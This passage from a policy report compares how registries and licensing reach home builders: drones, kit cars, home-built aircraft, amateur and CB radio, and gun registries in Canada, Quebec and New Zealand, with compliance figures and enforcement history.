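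*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* lists Europe and Japan beside the United States as places that require Remote ID. Britain began phasing it in during 2026, starting with new factory-made models. That order makes sense for a regulator that wants quick results, since a handful of manufacturers can equip most new drones, but it leaves home-built drones among the last to start broadcasting.

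### Do limits on foreign drones encourage home building?

American policy since late 2025 might push more people to build their own drones. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves radio equipment, keeps a "Covered List" of products that the government considers a national security risk. New products on the list cannot get the approval that most electronic devices need before anyone can import or sell them. In December 2025 the FCC added foreign-made drones and their critical components to the list, a move that observers widely saw as aimed at DJI and other Chinese makers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026).

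The limits apply to much more than finished Chinese drones. A product generally counts as foreign unless a company makes it in the United States and American components account for more than 65% of its cost. A drone designed in California and assembled in Vietnam is usually foreign, and so is one assembled in Texas from mostly imported parts. Within two weeks of adopting the policy, the FCC exempted products that met the American-content test or that the Pentagon had cleared, and in June 2026 it lifted the limits on toy drones, as Werner (2026) reports in *FCC No Longer Fears Chinese Toys, Lifts Ban On Super-Cheap Drones*.

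Buyers have faced limited pressure so far, because models approved before December 2025 can stay on sale. That may change. In July 2026 the FCC proposed to stop nine companies from importing and marketing drones and components it had already approved. The drone lawyer Jonathan Rupprecht stressed in sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026) that owners could keep flying the drones they had. A later proposal would restrict foreign drones with any of seven "military-grade" features, including thermal cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In *The “Military-Grade” Drone Ban*, an opinion piece in a gun magazine, Timm (2026) compares the list to those in assault weapons laws. He objects that search-and-rescue teams rely on thermal cameras, and warns that the proposal might disable some features on existing drones.

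The FCC's limits make factory-made drones scarcer and more expensive, which makes building one more attractive. FCC rules also let a person make up to five devices for personal use without approval, as long as they are not for sale and not built from a kit. But the builder still has to buy parts, and the limits on critical components make it harder to get new versions of the flight controllers, cameras and radio links that hobbyists use, which come largely from China. The FCC has less influence over propellers and carbon-fibre frames, which contain no electronics, need no approval and can be printed at home.

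Nobody appears to have published evidence that the limits have led more people to build their own drones. Evidence could come from sales of parts, or from the share of recreational Remote ID registrations that use an added module, which was 24% in April 2025, before the limits began. A rise in that share could mean more home building, but it could also mean that people were keeping older factory-made drones for longer, which the limits also encourage. To tell the two apart, the FAA would have to ask people who register whether they built the drone themselves.

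## Why do home-built cars and aircraft usually end up registered?

British and American law requires owners to register a car before they drive it on public roads, even if they built it themselves. Builders have a strong reason to comply, because a car that can't go on the road is of little use. Aircraft owners are in a similar position.

A kit car is a car, often styled after an old sports car, that a company sells as parts for the buyer to assemble. Many builders add an engine, gearbox and axles from an older "donor" car, so officials have to decide whether the result is a new car or an old one.

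### A kit car in Britain

Carmakers get official approval for each model, and that approval covers every car they build to the same design. A home builder makes only one car, so that car needs Individual Vehicle Approval (IVA), in which a government examiner inspects the finished vehicle, including its brakes, lights, seat belts and emissions.

The builder then applies to the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA), which keeps the British register. The government guide *Kit-built vehicles* lists what to send, including proof of approval, build plans and official receipts for the parts. According to DVLA's *Making changes to a vehicle* (2026), receipts for major components must come from identifiable suppliers and show any serial number, and applicants must prove their name and address. DVLA may inspect the car to check that it matches the paperwork. It will not register a car that fails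 the approval test.

Every registered vehicle needs a vehicle identification number (VIN) stamped into its structure. If a home-built car has no VIN, or its identity is in doubt, DVLA can issue a new one. The registration number on British plates is separate and normally indicates when the car was new, so DVLA also has to decide the car's age. To do so, it looks at six major components: the chassis or one-piece bodyshell, the engine or motor, the transmission, the steering, the axles and the suspension.

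| What the builder used | Number on the plates | IVA test |
|---|---|---|
| All new parts, or all new except one reconditioned part | Current number, like a new car's | Required |
| The donor car's unaltered chassis or bodyshell and two of its other major components | The donor's own number | Not normally required |
| A new kit chassis or an altered donor chassis, and two of the donor's major components | A number based on the donor's age | Required |
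| Too few parts from one donor, or parts of unknown origin | A number beginning with Q | Required |

A Q plate shows buyers that the car's age or identity is uncertain. The car is no harder to trace, because DVLA still records the owner's name and address.

Until recently, owners who altered a car too much could lose its original registration number. DVLA relaxed its policies from 26 August 2025, after a consultation that drew more than 1,350 responses (DVLA, 2025). Owners no longer have to report a like-for-like repair unless it changes details in the log book (the car's registration document). They must still report major structural changes and conversions to electric power, but the car keeps its VIN and registration number. They must also report replacing a whole chassis, even with an identical one.

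The change removed much of the penalty for reporting honestly. People who lost an original number under the old policies can reapply at any time, according to *Q Plates & VINs explained* by the HCVA, which represents historic vehicle owners. The rules for cars built entirely from kits did not change.

### A kit car in California

American states run their own car registries, and most have a category for home-built cars. California calls a vehicle "specially constructed" if someone other than a licensed manufacturer built it for private use and not for resale.

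Under the California Department of Motor Vehicles manual *7.090 Specially Constructed Vehicles* (2020), a motorcycle that someone assembles entirely from Harley-Davidson parts is registered as specially constructed. It is not legally a Harley-Davidson, because Harley-Davidson did not build it. Changing the look of a factory-built car does not put it in this category, so a Volkswagen with a grille like a Rolls-Royce's is still a Volkswagen.

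To register a car in this category, the builder has to:

- submit a statement of construction that gives the cost of materials and labour
- supply receipts or bills of sale for the body, frame, transmission and engine
- take the car to the California Highway Patrol, which looks for an existing VIN and assigns one if necessary
- pass a safety inspection
- pass a smog test by a state-appointed referee, who attaches a label to the car

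Some builders must also buy a bond equal to the car's value, which can compensate anyone who later proves that the car or its parts belonged to them. Much of this procedure is about theft. A car builder mainly has to show that the parts are not stolen, whereas a gunmaker who applies to California for a serial number undergoes a background check.

The smog test can be the hardest step, because a new car with a 40-year-old engine is unlikely to meet today's emissions standards. California's *SB 100* (2001) therefore relaxed the rules for the first 500 specially constructed cars and pickups each year. According to SEMA, a trade association for makers of car parts and accessories, the owner can ask the referee to apply the standards for the engine's year or for the era the car most resembles. If the car resembles nothing in particular, it counts as a 1960 model, from before California required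 emission controls.

California limits the concession to the first 500 first-time applications each year, but it doesn't cap registration itself. Under Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 4750.1*, the state treats a car in any later application as a model of the current year. Its builder must then meet current standards, wait for next year's quota or look for a way round the rules.

Some owners did get round them. A modern replica of a 1965 sports car escapes smog checks if it is registered as a real 1965 car, because California exempts petrol cars that old. By 2009 the state had offered owners of wrongly registered cars an amnesty from prosecution. SEMA News reported that one way to use it was to pay all back taxes and penalties and apply for one of the 500 places. Owners who did this competed with new builders for them. A 2010 bill to raise the quota to 750 passed the Assembly but lost by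 three votes to five in a Senate committee.

The concession made registration practical for some builders, but the limit gave others a reason to lie about their cars. The registry therefore included those cars but described them falsely.

### What makes owners comply?

A car on the road is easy to check because police, parking wardens and neighbours can see its plates, and cameras can compare them with the register. Britain has more than 18,000 plate-reading cameras, which make about 90 million readings a day, according to Road Safety Knowledge Centre's *Ghosts on the road*.

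Frequent use makes even a small risk of getting caught add up. Suppose police have a 1 in 200 chance of noticing an unregistered car on any one trip. The chance that they notice it at least once in n trips is

1 − (1 − 1/200)ⁿ

If an unregistered car had a 0.5% chance of being caught on each trip, someone who drove it to work and back every day would have a 95% chance of being caught within about 300 days, or 600 trips. Someone who drove it to two shows a year and home again would have about a 2% chance each year. The real chance per trip is unknown, but the comparison helps explain why a registry works better for a car than for a pistol that stays in a drawer.

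Insurance adds a second check, by a company with its own money at risk. Drivers in Britain and almost every American state need insurance or some other proof that they can pay for damage. An insurer will usually ask for the car's number, and British police can look the number up in a national insurance database.

Registration also protects the car's resale value. DVLA warns that people who buy a vehicle without a VIN or registration number may lose both the vehicle and their money if police suspect it is stolen. A careful buyer will refuse such a car or pay much less for it, so even a builder who rarely drives has a reason to register.

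Car registration also excludes far fewer people than gun registration does. A criminal record can stop someone in California from registering a home-made gun, but it does not stop anyone from registering a car, and the driving test is separate from registration.

### How many cars escape the register?

Neither Britain nor the United States appears to publish a regular count of home-built cars, and California's quota covers only one group of them. Britain does have a good survey of whether vehicles in general are properly taxed. Owners must tax every vehicle they use on public roads, even if the rate is zero.

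The Department for Transport's *Vehicle excise duty evasion statistics* (2023) estimated that 1.3% of vehicles in traffic were untaxed, and that there were 498,000 untaxed vehicles nationally. The estimates drew on cameras at 269 roadside sites, which recorded more than a million vehicles in June and early July 2023.

Most untaxed vehicles are registered, but their owners have fallen behind on the tax. Of the untaxed vehicles with a matching record, 79% had a tax licence that had expired, and 2% had no record of ever having one. More than half had been untaxed for less than two months. Untaxed vehicles were 1.3% of those on the road, so if 2% of them had never had a licence, that would be about one in every 4,000 vehicles on the road.

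That figure is rough, because 12% of the observations had no match in the licensing records. Even if all of those were vehicles that had never entered the system, the share would be only about one in 550. Neither figure includes vehicles with false plates that copy another vehicle's valid number, because the survey cannot detect them. Even so, the share is far smaller than among California's home-made guns, most of which never entered the state's records.

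The survey also shows that the car register is weakest when vehicles change hands. DVLA had no current owner on record for about 22% of untaxed vehicles, which it classes as "between keepers", compared with 1% of taxed ones. An officer who looks up such a car may find only the person who sold it. Since 2014, tax has ended automatically when a vehicle is sold, so the buyer has to deal with DVLA straight away. Federal gun records have no equivalent for private resales.

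### Home-built aircraft

The FAA has registered home-built aeroplanes for decades. Their builders do not have to meet the design and production standards that apply to aircraft factories, provided that amateurs made and assembled most of the aircraft solely for their own education or recreation.

Under what pilots call the 51% rule, a company can sell an aeroplane kit with many finished parts, but it must leave most of the construction tasks to the buyer. This stops companies from selling an almost finished aeroplane as a home-built one. Builders keep photographs, receipts and a log to prove that they did the work. The rule for home-built drones sets no minimum share of the work that the builder must do.

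An American builder registers a home-built aircraft much as a British builder registers a kit car. The FAA requires evidence of ownership, such as a bill of sale for the kit, and issues a registration number beginning with N, which the builder must display on the outside of the aircraft. The builder also attaches a metal plate with their name and a serial number, so the law in effect treats an amateur as a small manufacturer.

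An FAA inspector or an approved private inspector then examines the aircraft and its paperwork. If it passes, it gets an experimental airworthiness certificate, and the builder normally has to fly 25 or 40 hours of tests within a limited area before carrying passengers. The word "experimental" must appear near the entrance, which, like a Q plate, shows other people that the machine did not come through the ordinary route.

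Pilots register home-built aircraft partly because airports, insurers and buyers expect the paperwork, and because other people can see the registration number. The FAA can also authorise builders to do the yearly inspection of the aircraft they built. Someone who hides a home-built aeroplane from the FAA loses these benefits and has to keep a large, noisy machine out of sight.

Registration has not made home-built aircraft as safe as factory-made ones. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2012 that home-built aircraft made up nearly 10% of the American general aviation fleet, which excludes airlines and the armed forces, but accounted for about 15% of its accidents and 21% of its fatal accidents in 2011. The risks may have changed since then. Investigators could make this comparison because they knew roughly how many home-built aircraft existed, a figure they don't have for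 home-built drones.

Ultralights are the main exception. Since 1982, the FAA has let people fly these very small aircraft without registering them, having them inspected or holding a pilot's licence. A powered ultralight must have one seat, weigh less than 254 pounds (115 kilograms) empty, carry no more than five US gallons of fuel and fly no faster than 55 knots (about 100 kilometres an hour) at full power. Pilots may fly one only for sport or recreation, and not over crowded or built-up areas.

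Those limits reduce the danger to other people, which reasonably makes up for the lack of a registration record. But some owners flew machines that needed registration because they were too heavy or had a second seat. When the FAA created a light-sport category in 2004, it gave these owners until January 2008 to register under easier terms. As with California's amnesty, regulators accepted that repeating the original rule would not get these owners to register.

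### Ways round the system

Some owners register in a convenient place instead of avoiding registration. Montana has no general sales tax and does not require smog tests, so people elsewhere in the United States set up Montana companies to own their cars. The plate is genuine but is registered to the company, so police may need another inquiry to find the driver. Home builders can do the same to avoid strict local rules, although their home state may treat it as tax evasion.

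Other vehicles never need to be registered because they stay off public roads. California's air regulator (CARB, 2024) allows businesses to build and sell cars that do not meet emissions rules if the cars are for competition and not for highway use. But a track car driven home from the circuit is on a public road without registration. In Britain, owners can declare a registered vehicle off the road and stop paying tax, but 5% of the untaxed vehicles that the 2023 survey found in traffic had been declared off the road.

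False plates are a bigger problem. A cloned plate copies the number of another vehicle, preferably one of the same model and colour. A "ghost plate" carries a film or coating that makes it hard for cameras to read. Cloning is worse for tracing because the registry gives police the wrong name, and the owner of the copied number may receive the fines.

British estimates of plate fraud vary widely because they measure different things:

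- Auto Express cites a police chiefs' estimate of up to 20,000 cloned cars, which is about one vehicle in 2,000.
- The BVRLA, which represents car rental and leasing companies, reports 11,395 suspected cases of cloning in 2025, up from 7,430 in 2021. Some of the rise may come from better reporting.
- A cross-party group of MPs and peers says that as many as one vehicle in 15 may carry a plate that breaks the rules. That broad category includes ghost plates but also other modified plates.

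The last figure deserves the most caution. It is about five times the share of untaxed vehicles in traffic.

The supply of plates is a clearer weakness. *Parliamentary group uncovers widespread number plate illegality*, from the British motoring organisation RAC, reports that DVLA has 34,455 registered suppliers, many working from homes or small workshops, and that there are no background checks. Sellers are supposed to check a customer's documents, but many do not, according to Regtransfers, a seller of personalised numbers, in its summary of the cross-party group's report. So although Britain inspects a home-built car thoroughly before giving it a number, almost anyone can make the plate.

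Using a cloned plate can lead to up to two years in prison, while the usual penalty for a plate that merely breaks the rules is £100, according to a 2026 ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Vehicle Number Plates*. Ministers have proposed penalty points and seizure of the vehicle. In September 2026 the Department for Transport also announced funding for a national policing centre. The centre will test goggles that reveal plates designed to defeat cameras.

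Light electric vehicles have undermined registration less visibly. British law treats an electric bicycle as an ordinary bicycle if its motor is rated at no more than 250 watts and stops helping at 15.5 miles an hour. One that exceeds either limit is a motor vehicle and needs approval, registration and insurance. But people can buy a motor kit online and fit it to an old bicycle in an afternoon, and few then apply for an inspection. Privately owned electric scooters have also counted as motor vehicles, but their owners have had no practical way to register them for the road.

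Most of what makes car owners register their cars doesn't apply to overpowered electric bicycles. The bicycles are cheap, police don't expect to see plates on them, and most buyers don't ask for papers. An officer also can't easily tell an overpowered bicycle from a legal one without testing it. As with cars, the duty to register depends on use in public, but a rider can use the bicycle every day without anyone checking.

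## Why does amateur radio license the person and not the home-made transmitter?

Amateur radio is a hobby in which people use their own stations to talk to one another, try out equipment and pass messages in emergencies. Amateurs have built transmitters at home for more than a century. In the United States they need a licence from the FCC to transmit, but they don't have to register a home-made transmitter, number it or show it to an inspector.

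Licensing the person suits radio because a transmitter does nothing until somebody switches it on, and then strangers can hear it. The FCC also tried licensing the users of Citizens Band (CB), a short-range radio service for the general public. Many people ignored the requirement, and in 1983 the agency abolished it because the licence did too little to justify the cost of issuing it.

### The examination and the call sign

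Part 97 of the federal communications regulations sets the rules for amateur radio (eCFR, *Amateur Radio Service*). An applicant must pass a written exam supervised by at least three volunteer examiners. The entry-level exam has 35 multiple-choice questions on the rules, operating practice, basic electronics and safety, and the pass mark is 26. The FCC issues successful applicants a call sign, a unique string of letters and numbers, and lists it with the holder's name and address in a public database. The licence lasts ten years. Two harder exams give access to more frequencies.

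Amateurs must send their call sign at the end of each conversation and at least every ten minutes during it. Anyone listening can look up the name behind the call sign, whereas only the FAA can match a drone's Remote ID number to a name. Licence holders are responsible for everything their station transmits, even when they let somebody else use it. The rules limit the signal's power, generally to 1,500 watts, and how far it may spill into other people's frequencies, but builders decide how to stay within those limits.

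Roughly three-quarters of a million Americans hold an amateur licence, but fewer are active, because some lose interest or die years before their licence expires. Nobody knows how many transmitters amateurs own or how many of those are home-built. If police find an abandoned transmitter, the licence database won't help them identify the owner unless the owner wrote a call sign on it.

### Testing the user or testing the set

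In other radio services, the FCC checks the equipment because it doesn't check the user. CB users need no licence, but according to the House Committee on Commerce's *State and Local Enforcement of Regulations Regarding Use of Citizens Band Radio* (2000), they may use only an unmodified set that the FCC has certified. Low-power devices covered by Part 15 of the regulations, such as garage-door openers and Wi-Fi equipment, need no licence either.

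| | Amateur radio | Citizens Band | Low-power devices (Part 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Examination and licence | No licence since 1983 | No licence |
| Factory-made transmitter | No certification, except for most amplifiers | Certification | Certification |
| Home-built transmitter | Allowed | Not allowed | Up to five, not from a kit |

The FCC explained in its *Review of Personal Radio Services Rules* (2010) that it lets most people use personal radios without individual licences because there are so many devices. Testing one sample of a model costs far less than testing everyone who buys one.

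The Part 15 allowance for home builders, in eCFR's *Home-built devices*, is the same five-device rule that applies to home-made drones. *Home-Built Transmitters that are Not for Sale* (2016) adds that builders should test their devices if they can, and otherwise follow good engineering practice. Builders can't sell the devices, which must not interfere with licensed radio services and must accept any interference they receive.

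A kit company can't use that allowance to sell unapproved Part 15 transmitters, but it can sell most transmitter kits to amateurs. Heathkit, an American company, sold such kits for decades. Part 97 makes the licence holder responsible for the signal, so it matters much less who built the transmitter.

### Why amateurs mostly comply

An illegal transmission can be traced to its source. A direction-finding receiver measures the bearing from which a signal arrives, and bearings from two or more places cross near the transmitter. At 1,000 kilometres, an error of one degree puts the line about 17 kilometres off, so distant stations narrow the search to a district and agents then find the transmitter with a receiver in a vehicle. In early 2012 the FCC's direction-finding centre picked up a signal interfering with safety communications, and agents traced it to a CB user, according to *FCC Fines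 CBer for Operating Illegal Transmitter with Linear*, published by the American Radio Relay League (ARRL), the national association of radio amateurs. (A linear is a power amplifier.) The FCC proposed a fine of $12,500 and cut it to $500 after seeing the man's finances.

Direction finding requires a signal that lasts long enough, or comes back often enough, for someone to take a bearing. The House committee noted that CB users are hard to catch because they transmit intermittently. Amateurs are easier to find because many transmit for hours from a fixed address with a large aerial on the roof.

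The licence is also worth having because it lets a ham use far more power and many more frequencies than a CB user, and talk to other hams. American amateurs may generally talk only to other licensed stations, so someone without a call sign soon finds that nobody answers. Contests, awards and clubs also rely on call signs. A person could invent one, but other hams can check it against the licence database in seconds.

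Amateurs also police each other, but the law had to change before they could do much of this for the government. The Communications Act's secrecy provisions made it legally awkward for an amateur to report what someone else had said on the air. In September 1982 Congress exempted amateur transmissions from those provisions and let the FCC use volunteers to run examinations and listen for rule-breaking (Clift, *"RFI Bill" Becomes Law*, 1982, in the ARRL's magazine).

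Under an agreement that the FCC and the ARRL signed in 2019, trained Volunteer Monitors listen to the amateur bands. They write to people who break minor rules, commend good operators and pass serious cases to the FCC. The FCC seems to fine only a handful of amateurs in a typical year. That may be because amateurs behave well or because the agency has other priorities, and nobody has measured what share of breaches the volunteers notice.

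Passing the examination does not stop a person from misusing a radio. During an Idaho wildfire in 2021, a licensed amateur repeatedly broke in on the firefighters' frequency. He was easy to find because he kept talking. A fire official drove to a nearby airstrip and found him there, and the FCC proposed a $34,000 fine the next year.

### The amplifier kits

The FCC made an exception to its relaxed approach for power amplifiers because CB users were buying them. A CB set puts out about 4 watts. Amplifiers that raised this about tenfold cost less than $85, and manufacturers designed and advertised them for CB, according to GAO's *Actions Taken or Needed to Curb Widespread Abuse of the Citizens Band* (1975). The extra power disrupted neighbours' televisions and telephones. In January 1975 the FCC banned the sale, import and use of amplifiers that could work on CB frequencies.

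The ban left a gap, since a company could sell an amplifier as amateur equipment to someone who would plug a CB set into it. The FCC closed it in 1978. In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Invites Comments on Eliminating Gain Limit on Amateur Amplifiers* reports that the aim was to stop manufacturers from marketing to CB users amplifiers approved for amateur stations. The ARRL lists the main limits:

- Manufactured amplifiers working below 144 MHz needed FCC approval.
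- They could not work between 24 and 35 MHz, a range that includes the CB channels at about 27 MHz.
- They had to need at least 50 watts of input, far more than a legal CB set produces.
- They could not multiply power by more than 15 decibels.

Decibels are logarithmic, so 15 decibels is a factor of 10^(15/10), or about 32. Under the 15-decibel limit, a 4-watt set could reach at most about 126 watts, even if someone got around the minimum input.

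The rules covered kits as well as finished amplifiers. They defined a kit as a number of parts that make an amplifier when assembled, even if the buyer needs more parts to finish it. A company therefore could not avoid the rules by leaving out a few components, as sellers of 80% frames later did with gun rules. An amateur could still build one amplifier a year for their own station without approval.

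The FCC could also refuse to approve an amplifier because of easily altered wiring, circuit boards laid out to take extra parts, or instructions for an illegal modification. The rules still require the FCC to refuse any amplifier that someone can easily modify to work between 26 and 28 MHz. In 2022, ATF applied a similar test to gun kits, considering the seller's instructions as well as how readily someone could convert the kits.

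Such a test caused less trouble for radio owners than Justice Thomas feared it would cause for AR-15 owners. The FCC applied it to manufacturers before their products went on sale, so buyers of approved amplifiers did not have to guess whether theirs passed.

Dealers still often sold amplifiers without approval. In a letter to the owner of Appalachia Electronics C.B. Shop, the FCC warned that amplifiers "or amplifier kits" for frequencies below 144 MHz needed approval. ARRL's *FCC Ups the Ante in Proposing Huge Fine on CB Operator* describes a case in which agents found two amplifiers, one of which could put out nearly 150 watts, at the home of a man who had been interrupting other CB users. The FCC presumes that a CB user has used any amplifier on the premises if there is other evidence of excess power, so agents don't have to catch someone with the amplifier switched on.

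The limits also affected honest amateurs. The range from 24 to 35 MHz includes the popular ten-metre amateur band, just above CB, so companies sold amplifiers with that band disabled. Some suppliers would send a modification kit to customers who showed a copy of an amateur licence, in effect checking licences at the point of sale.

The FCC relaxed the rules in its *Amateur Service Rules* (2006), after deciding that some restrictions on manufacturers were unnecessary. It dropped the minimum input and narrowed the forbidden range to 26 to 28 MHz. That range contains no amateur band, so amateurs regained their frequencies while CB users remained shut out.

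The gain limit survived, and better technology has made it more of a nuisance. A transmitter has to supply about 47 watts to reach the legal maximum of 1,500 watts through an amplifier that multiplies power by 32. Many small modern sets produce 10 watts or less, so they can reach at most about 316 watts. ARRL's *FCC Invites Comments on Petition to Eliminate 15 dB Gain Limit* reports that the amplifier distributor Expert Linears America asked the FCC to drop the limit in 2016, calling it a holdover from the campaign against CB amplifiers. The ARRL supported the request.

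### Citizens Band

CB began in its familiar form in 1958. Users needed a licence and a call sign, as amateurs did, but they took no examination. They could buy a factory-made set, and the FCC granted licences by post. In 1975, according to GAO, an examiner spent about two minutes on each application.

CB grew slowly until the oil crisis of 1973 and 1974, when the country adopted a speed limit of 55 miles an hour and truckers began using CB to warn each other about police radar. Films and songs then made CB a craze. The number of licences rose from 1.1 million to 1.5 million in the first half of 1975. The FCC commissioner James Quello wrote in *C B Radio* (1976) that the agency was receiving about 600,000 applications a month. The post office had returned between 5,000 and 6,000 licences, he wrote, for reasons such as wrong addresses and people moving house, so some of the FCC's new records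 were already inaccurate.

GAO's audit is the best evidence on how CB users behaved. FCC inspectors who checked trucks with CB sets found that nearly 57% of the operators had no licence. Truckers had more reason than most users to stay anonymous, so the unlicensed share of all users was probably lower. The FCC thought about a third of serious violators were unlicensed, while other estimates of the unlicensed share of all violators ranged from 50% to 80%.

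Licensed CB users often hid their identity as well. Failure to give a call sign was the most common violation the FCC cited in fiscal year 1974, accounting for 2,398 of about 9,600 violations. Many used nicknames such as Silver Fox and Mule Skinner. Hams treat a call sign as a mark of membership, while CB users made the nickname part of the fun.

The penalties also gave anyone who understood them a reason not to apply for a licence. The FCC could fine only licence holders, so an unlicensed user who committed the same offence usually got a warning letter. Fines were rare anyway. The FCC issued 1,159 in fiscal year 1974, about one for every thousand licences, and routinely cut them from $100 to $25. It had planned 13 travelling enforcement teams but could afford only four, and GAO's auditors saw a team take as long as an hour to find one violator.

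The FCC considered making every new CB set automatically transmit an identifying code, much like Remote ID, but CB never got the system. In its reply to GAO, the agency warned that it would still have to register each set to a user and register it again after every resale. It expected that it would take six to eight years for most sets to have the feature, and thought some users would alter their sets to defeat it.

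In June 1976 White House staff who favoured deregulation met CB manufacturers and user groups, expecting them to welcome an end to the CB licence. A memo in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Citizen's Band Radio* (1976) records that the manufacturers and user groups unanimously wanted to keep the licence, because it reminded users that they were responsible for their sets. They suggested issuing it in the shop, "similar to that used for firearms". A handwritten note on the memo adds that the Council of Economic Advisers thought the licence was of no use for law enforcement. The White House dropped the matter.

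By 1982 Congress and the FCC had accepted the economists' view. *FCC Ready to Set Aside CB License Requirement* (Mayer, 1982) reported that the FCC was still approving 55,000 licences a month, nearly all automatically, and that officials saw few if any benefits. *Public Law 97-259* (U.S. Congress, 1982), the same act that let volunteers examine amateurs, allowed the FCC to stop requiring CB licences. The Christian Science Monitor's *CB radio* reported in May 1983 that the requirement would end in mid-June, saving more than $360,000 a year. The number of licensees had fallen from about 14 million in 1979 to between 5 and 8 million, so the saving was five to seven cents a year per licensee, which suggests the FCC was doing little with the records.

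Congress put the number of unlicensed users at 2 million, or about 10% of all CB operators. That is hard to reconcile with the truck inspections or with the licence totals, since 2 million unlicensed users and 5 to 8 million licensees would make the unlicensed share 20% to 29%. One licence could cover a whole household, which may explain part of the gap. On any of these figures, CB licensing still reached a far larger share of users than California's serial-number law has reached among people who build guns. CB licensing failed mainly because the FCC got little from the licences people did hold.

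Because the licence required no test, people could get one without learning the rules. A copy of the regulations cost $5.35 from the Government Printing Office, more than the $4 licence. Joseph Casey, who ran the FCC's investigations branch, told the Monitor that many violators "just didn't know any better" and copied what they heard on the air. After the licence ended, the FCC required manufacturers to pack the rules in every carton.

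Hams, by contrast, wanted a tighter system. In 1981 the ARRL asked Congress to let the FCC require people to show a licence before buying a transmitter from a shop. Senate staff dropped the request because, Clift writes, it was controversial enough to sink the whole bill.

Enforcement of the CB rules remained limited afterwards. The House committee reported in 2000 that the FCC gave CB complaints low priority, and it backed a bill to let states and cities enforce some of the rules. Congress passed the bill that year.

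### Cheap handsets and software

Importers have an incentive to call a CB set an amateur one because amateur transmitters need no certification. The ARRL raised this with the FCC in 2010, when the FCC was reviewing its CB rules. Retailers also alter sets after certification. According to ARRL's *FCC Targets Online Retailer in Citation*, one shop offered modifications for 35 makes and models of CB radio, including more powerful output stages and extra frequencies.

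The same thing happened with walkie-talkies as with CB, on a smaller scale. Companies sold millions of handsets that combined licence-free channels with channels that required a licence, and many buyers never applied for one (ARRL, *FCC Personal Radio Service Revisions Will Affect GMRS, FRS, CB*, 2017). The FCC responded by letting people use the lower-power handsets without a licence.

For about $25, a buyer with no licence can order a Chinese Baofeng handset that transmits on amateur frequencies and, with a few key presses, on some that police forces and businesses use. In 2018 the FCC cited the importer Amcrest for selling a model that could transmit outside the frequencies its approval covered. Enforcement against importers can limit what shops sell, but it doesn't affect the radios people already have.

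Software-defined radios weaken equipment approval more fundamentally. The circuits of an ordinary transmitter largely fix the frequency and type of signal, but in a software-defined radio a program controls both. A hobbyist can buy a general-purpose board for a few hundred dollars and use free software to make it imitate many kinds of transmitter. An inspector who examines the board therefore learns little about what its owner will do with it, just as examining a 3D printer reveals little about whether its owner will print a gun.

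Amateur licensing is less exposed, because it never depended on approving the hardware, and receivers can still measure the direction of a signal from a software-defined radio. The weak point is noticing the signal. Hams recognise a stranger's voice or a missing call sign, but a computer can send a burst of data that lasts a fraction of a second and sounds like noise to a human listener.

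## What separates the registries that reach home builders from those that do not?

Car and aircraft registries and amateur radio licensing seem to reach most people who build their own equipment, but few people who build guns in California ask the state for a serial number. Home building may not fully explain the difference, because governments have sometimes ordered people to register factory-made guns they already owned. These owners are much like home builders, since no shop fills in the form and the state learns about the gun only if the owner comes forward.

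### Registering factory-made guns

Canada has registered handguns since 1934. The Firearms Act of 1995 extended registration to rifles and shotguns, known as long guns. Owners needed a licence by January 2001 and had to register every gun by January 2003. Many waited until near the deadline. The Department of Justice Canada's *Firearm Statistics* puts the number of registered guns at 1.9 million at the end of 2001, 5.8 million a year later and 7 million at the end of 2004.

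Estimates of coverage vary. NRA-ILA's *1.6 Million Shun Gun Registry* (2003), which summarises a newspaper report, says about 1.6 million long guns, one in five, were still unregistered when a grace period ended in June 2003. A 2004 speech on the website of the RCMP, Canada's federal police, puts compliance at nearly 90%, but the speaker relied on three-year-old estimates of how many guns there were.

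Nobody knew how many long guns Canada had. Vic Toews, the public safety minister when Canada abolished its long-gun registry, complained that officials could raise the compliance rate by assuming fewer guns, according to the parliamentary record on openparliament.ca. The registry held 6.69 million long guns in March 2009, which is 84% of the 8 million implied by the 2003 report but only 48% of the 14 million Toews used as an example. Hawaii, one of the few American states with a gun registry, has the same problem. The Hawaii Attorney General's *Attorney General Releases Annual Firearm Registration Statistics* (2004) reported 14,924 registrations in 2003 but could give only a police estimate, over a million, for the total number of guns in private hands.

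Canada gave up some accuracy to get more guns registered. The government accepted incomplete descriptions before the deadline and did not check them against the guns, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canadian Firearms Program* (2006). Later checks on almost 142,000 guns that changed hands corrected the make in 12% of records and the serial number in 3%. Wrong addresses were probably a bigger problem for tracing. About 23% of the letters telling owners that their registration was no longer valid came back undelivered, though people whose licences have lapsed may be more likely than most to have moved.

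The cost did much more political damage. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Costs of Implementing the Canadian Firearms Program* (2002) found that the Justice Department had not properly explained the program's dramatic cost increase to Parliament. According to the RCMP's *Canadian Firearms Program Evaluation* (2010), the net cost from 1995 to March 2007 was C$1.09 billion. That covers licensing as well as registration, and in 2008–09 registration accounted for only C$22.3 million of the program's planned C$86.5 million. A study for the RCMP estimated that ending long-gun registration would save C$1.6 million to C$4 million a year, according to Maclean's' *Savings would fall between $1.6 million and $4-million*. A spokesman for Toews had said the registry cost C$2 billion. Even if that was right, abolishing the registry could not recover money already spent.

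Canada's Parliament ended long-gun registration in April 2012. For several years before that, the government had repeatedly extended an amnesty for owners who had not complied, and people told the RCMP's evaluators that this had convinced owners they did not need to register. Canada still registers handguns and some other types of gun, and had 1.25 million registered guns in 2025, according to the Government of Canada.

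Quebec went to court to keep its share of the long-gun records, lost, and opened its own registry in January 2018. A year later, *Oh Canada, How's That Gun Registration Working Out?* (2019), in the NRA magazine America's 1st Freedom, mocked it for registering fewer than 285,000 of a predicted 1.6 million guns. But the number had passed a million by March 2020 and reached 1,292,230 in February 2026, according to Quebec's Ministry of Public Security (2026). That is about 81% of the prediction, even though the ministry's figure excludes business-owned guns.

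New Zealand stopped registering most rifles and shotguns in 1983 because its records were poor. Police kept the records on paper in separate indexes around the country, and a police study found mistakes in 66% of the entries, according to *Identifying the Value of Firearm Registration* (Loan, 2019), a paper for the campaign group Gun Control NZ. Police concluded that the records could help investigations but did not help control guns, and the country switched to vetting and licensing owners.

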